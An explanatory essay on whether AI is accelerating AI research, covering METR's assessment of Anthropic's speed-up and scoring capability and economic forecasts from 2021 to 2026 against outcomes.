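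METR estimates that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or the earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low. In the second case, part of the measured speed-up would be a measurement error.

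The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that, from released models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

Despite the access, this is largely a benchmark result. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not carry over to messier work. Naam's criticism of METR's horizons also applies here.

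METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI's help with research causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

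Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as a speed-up by a factor of two, and whether the company had reached that threshold could depend on rounding. Its public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic considered the estimate more likely too high than too low but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

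### Faster researchers and faster progress

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labor, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about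 ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's estimate could be well off in either direction and people are bad at judging their own speed-up. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use at Anthropic provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the company's framing. METR's earlier research also showed how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's November survey, in which the median researcher would hypothetically give up 30% of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents.

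In September, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, responded to a chart of how much research work Anthropic delegates to Claude. He objects to treating delegation as progress at all. He argues that delegating a task is not the same as automating it, and that automating tasks does not automate the whole process or make the field advance faster. His main precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify and so hard to hand over.

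Narayanan also argues that AI could make research worse as a collective effort. If everyone consults similar models, their ideas become more alike. Each researcher visibly produces more, but nobody can measure real progress until later, so organizations may optimize for output.

METR's later assessment addresses part of this objection, because it measured how fast model scores rose instead of how many tasks people delegated, and the scores did rise faster. It doesn't address the part about collective progress, because a score on well-specified tasks is still a form of output. Cotra's arithmetic partly supports Narayanan's view, since a roughly tenfold speed-up in labor produces only a twofold speed-up in progress. A forecaster who sees the share of delegated work double should therefore expect a much smaller change in the pace of research.

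### Code, experiments and agent use

OpenAI says the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to measure but hard to interpret. An agent may write 2,000 lines where a careful programmer would write 200, and the longer version counts as ten times as much output. People also write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a one-off tool to look at a single result. This code can be useful, but on average it is less valuable than the code they wrote when coding was slow.

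Kwa has tried to infer from an increase in code how much research has sped up. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the amount of useful code only up to a limit. A reader of his post considers a case where that other work used to take half of everyone's time. Even if coding became instant, people could do at most twice as much of the other work, so they would need at most twice as much code. Any larger increase means that the bottleneck is not strict or that some of the code adds little. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the modeling assumptions.

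A study that Ars Technica covered in October found this kind of bottleneck. As AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes it, coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review everything.

The number of experiments has similar problems. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's available compute had also grown significantly, and more compute permits more experiments even if nobody uses an agent. Requests for help may be a better indicator. Posts in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels declined during the year, and one team stopped holding office hours. Nobody has an obvious reason to inflate this measure, but it covers only troubleshooting.

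Agent use has risen fastest of all. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 worth of agent output a day. By October the median was $2,400, and researchers at the 90th percentile reached $23,000. OpenAI valued this use at the prices it charges customers, so the figures are not compute bills, as TechRadar's headline called them. The totals rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, run more agents at once, or use agents that write more before finishing a task. OpenAI itself lists activity and model choice among the possible causes. The fourfold increase in two months therefore can't be read as a fourfold gain in capability.

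### Revenue

The revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In early 2026, revenue was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year.

This apparent acceleration could occur even if every company grew at a constant rate. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster company becomes a larger part of the total. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it makes up most of the revenue.

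Revenue also depends on prices, so falling prices can hide progress. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated, a company that sells only that level needs 13 times as much use to earn the same revenue. Todd thinks prices are more likely to be below the value customers get than above it, because competition from open models is fierce.

According to AI Forecast Ledger, TechCrunch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion less than earlier projections. Unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI had doubled between March and October, so someone who used revenue as a capability proxy could have wrongly concluded that the models had disappointed. A shortfall can come from lower prices, customers moving to Anthropic or an overly optimistic projection, and the headline figure doesn't show which. Industry revenue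 is a better guide than one company's because the total still includes sales that OpenAI loses to Anthropic.

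## 2021 to 2026: forecasts scored against outcomes

Anyone could see that OpenAI's revenue fell short of earlier projections because the projections included numbers and dates. Many claims about future AI capability include neither, but since 2021 several groups have collected precise forecasts, and enough of the dates have passed to score them.

A capability forecast can fail because its proxy leaves out whatever drives progress next, or because the forecaster sees a trend but doesn't believe it. A forecast of AI's effects can also fail if models improve as expected but people use them in unexpected ways.

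### Contest mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people competed on the forecasting site Hypermind for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. One benchmark was MATH, a set of free-response math contest problems. The best model had scored 6.9% on it.

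| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

Following the trend would not have predicted the MATH result. Google announced its Minerva model on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed, and raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the announcement had come a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Google had trained Minerva on an extra 26 billion tokens of mathematical text and used the most common of its many answers to each problem, so forecasters would have had to anticipate new methods. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record,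 about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's score was at roughly the 75th percentile of that forecast, four years early.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored the next round, including Steinhardt's own forecasts from July 2022, which were close. MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and MMLU reached 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU again, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla would already give 74.2%.

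Steinhardt's reasoning was less accurate than his forecasts. He estimated the gain from larger models while holding the amount of training text constant, four months after Chinchilla had shown how much that amount matters. He also forgot that the next record holder might have less specialized training than Minerva, as it did. These two omissions pushed his MATH forecast in opposite directions.

### The 2022 tournament

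In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) to forecast threats to humanity. Some of the questions were about AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. On AI, the groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

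| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Timing explains part of the gap on MATH. According to Steinhardt, superforecasters at first gave a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. Minerva came out around the time those answers were due, and the AI experts may have heard about it sooner.

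Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Experts were also more optimistic about green technology, and there their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

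Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. This is weaker support for trend-following than it sounds, because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or events that were unlikely.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. It was one of the benchmarks in a survey by the AI Digest, which asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results for 421 respondents:

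| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

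The final median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because many people forecast late. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 24%, which already exceeded the median of the forecasts made before that announcement. Later respondents, who had seen this result, forecast much higher scores, and this removed most of the error in the median.

Respondents who forecast too low on Cybench often ignored its existing trend or assumed that companies would hide high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected developers to optimize for it and scores to rise steeply until the test saturated. Both arguments were reasonable, and Epoch AI could not find a convincing reason why scores fell short of the forecasts.

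These respondents were unusual, since the AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this to happen later did about as well on the one-year questions. The 2022 tournament likewise found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the risk of human extinction. Forecasters' accuracy on one-year benchmark questions is therefore little help in choosing between their forecasts for 2040.

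### Caught between two trends

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts repeatedly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these experts gave even odds that models would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Models reached 94% in September 2026.

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares these forecasts with the outcomes so far:

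| Measure | Todd's forecast for end of 2026 | Others' forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | mostly lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | 23% | well below Todd's on average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours | 3 hours | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | $90 billion (superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic only) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

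Todd gives two explanations for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated how fast a low score rises under steady improvement, because going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Extrapolating the trend in FrontierMath scores would have removed between a third and nearly all of the forecast error, depending on the starting point. The score rose from o3's 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later, an increase of about 0.8 in log-odds. Continuing at that pace would have given about 55% in September 2026. Starting instead from 2%, the best score before o3, would have given about 90%. Nobody could have known in advance which starting point was right.

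Cotra, whose biological anchors had also produced dates that were too late, made a similar compromise on January 14, 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, then raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real. Cotra's 80th percentile was about 40 hours.

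A five-hour horizon that doubles every seven months would reach about 18 hours after 13 months. Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR published faster estimates. Doubling every 4.3 months would give about 41 hours, and every 2.9 months about 112. In early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. Before anyone had measured a 24-hour horizon, Cotra judged that the first forecast had failed. That judgment was sound, because ten months remained and the horizon needed only one more doubling to reach 24 hours.

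### A famous open problem by 2054

The largest error was in forecasting original mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast was about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The announcement came less than two years after the survey and 28 years before the median date. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), the work reportedly took up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing.

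More recent forecasts were also far too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), published ten months before the solution, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040. Todd had given 7% for December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the solution. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

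A question's wording can add years to the answer. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) shows a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, but the question requires the system to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, on the 2023 version of the researcher survey, reports an even larger effect. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but not that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116. This 69-year gap makes such surveys a poor source of dates, because occupations are made up of tasks and slow adoption can't explain the difference when the question asked what would be possible.

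Some sceptical forecasters questioned the Mathematical Olympiad as a proxy because it gives talented students an afternoon to solve problems with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd likewise expected a larger gap between solving FrontierMath problems, which already have known answers, and producing new insights.

AI has solved open problems at rates far below the 94% benchmark score, so people who doubted that a high score would carry over to such problems were right to expect a drop. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each attempt and a computer check of every proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at an average cost of about $10,000 per solution, and the other models solved none. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) lists another 49 open problems attached to FrontierMath. By autumn, AI had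 solved five of them alone and five with human help, and one of these ten was in the highest category, "breakthrough".

They were wrong to expect the drop to last for decades. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and only 103 remained fully open. That share overstates how often the models succeed, because mathematicians seldom write papers about failed attempts, but it still represents hundreds of results. AI can also have a low success rate at $300 and still achieve a famous success at millions of dollars. Forecasters who asked only when AI would usually solve such problems would have failed to predict when it first solved one.

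There was some warning in May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that if a human had written a paper with this proof, it would have deserved acceptance by the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal. He or she also bet that progress would not level off soon.

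### AI 2027 and its revisions

In Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario, the best-known forecast of very fast progress, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The writers presented this as the most likely single course of events, though their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's co-writer Eli Lifland ranked first in RAND's forecasting initiative, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

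In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the jump to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Treating each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the group considers this a worse guide.

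One of the scenario's errors was to overestimate how much AI sped up programmers in early 2025. AI Futures Project told a reader that this happened because METR had not yet published its study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

The writers then moved their dates earlier three times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers. Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5, and he required an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months. He lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so this part of the revision rested on judgment.

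By August the group no longer wanted to depend on that choice. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and also tried extrapolating revenue, but their forecast dates moved only slightly.

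The largest change came on November 10, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that assessment to calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments slow development substantially. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

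The outcome of this forecast is not yet known. Its main evidence is METR's assessment, which gives a wide range for the speed-up and a tentative guess at how much of it is due to AI. The two measures of progress, 65% of the scenario's pace and five months ahead of it, are also not directly comparable, because the first averages many predictions and the second concerns only one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expect very rapid progress. Much of this re-evaluation was a response to the same METR assessment, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

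### Radiologists, code and agents

Some well-known forecasts were too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of American radiologists grew by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023, and there is still a shortage. These figures show that the career advice was bad, but they don't measure how well software could read scans in 2021, because demand for radiologists also depends on how many scans doctors order and on radiologists' other work.

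The same record lists three forecasts for 2025 as misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk expected AI to become smarter than any human. Its only hit among five settled forecasts is the Olympiad gold medal, on which Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against Christiano. But the site selects "the loudest public predictions", so a hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. State of AI Report, an annual review that grades all its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69.

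Amodei's forecast was more accurate for Anthropic than for the world. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites the company as saying by July 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of its code. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Leaders see their own staff using the newest models and can easily mistake that for what is about to happen everywhere.

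The forecasts about agents proved too optimistic and then too pessimistic within a few months. In October 2025, with Altman's year nearly over, Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, he described the same kind of tool as an earthquake for programmers. Wiblin found no breakthrough on the obstacles that sceptics had named, such as learning continually from experience. Most likely, errors at each step had become rare enough for agents to finish long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and at 99.9% the chance rises to 90%. Benchmark scores had stayed on trend throughout, but they did not show when agents would become worth using.

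### Use, revenue and jobs

Since 2024, forecasters have underestimated capability in large part because they distrusted the trend. The 2022 results on MATH surprised forecasters because of methods that the earlier scores didn't reflect. Neither cause explains the errors in forecasts of AI's effects, some of which were too low and others too high.

Spending and everyday use grew faster than expected. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. If they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed threefold growth, the top of the range many used, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. According to Todd, most forecasters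 expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Most forecasters did not expect large effects on employment or GDP by now, and those who did were wrong. Todd's prediction that most of the economy would carry on much as normal has held up. Some of the AI Digest's respondents thought job losses would help make technology a leading public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name it the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

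Revenue can grow this quickly without many job losses because a company will pay for an agent that does part of a job, but an agent has to do nearly all of the job to replace an employee. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so someone still has to do those. METR also compares models with people who are new to the software. In some cases an experienced employee might need only a tenth of the time, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale could be an hour's work for the person an agent would replace.

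Forecasts about competition and politics have a worse record than forecasts about capability. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and identifies the essay's claim that open models would fade as its clearest miss. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was right about chatbots, agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but wrong about a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralize its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo argues that competition and politics will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that nobody can forecast them by extrapolating trends.
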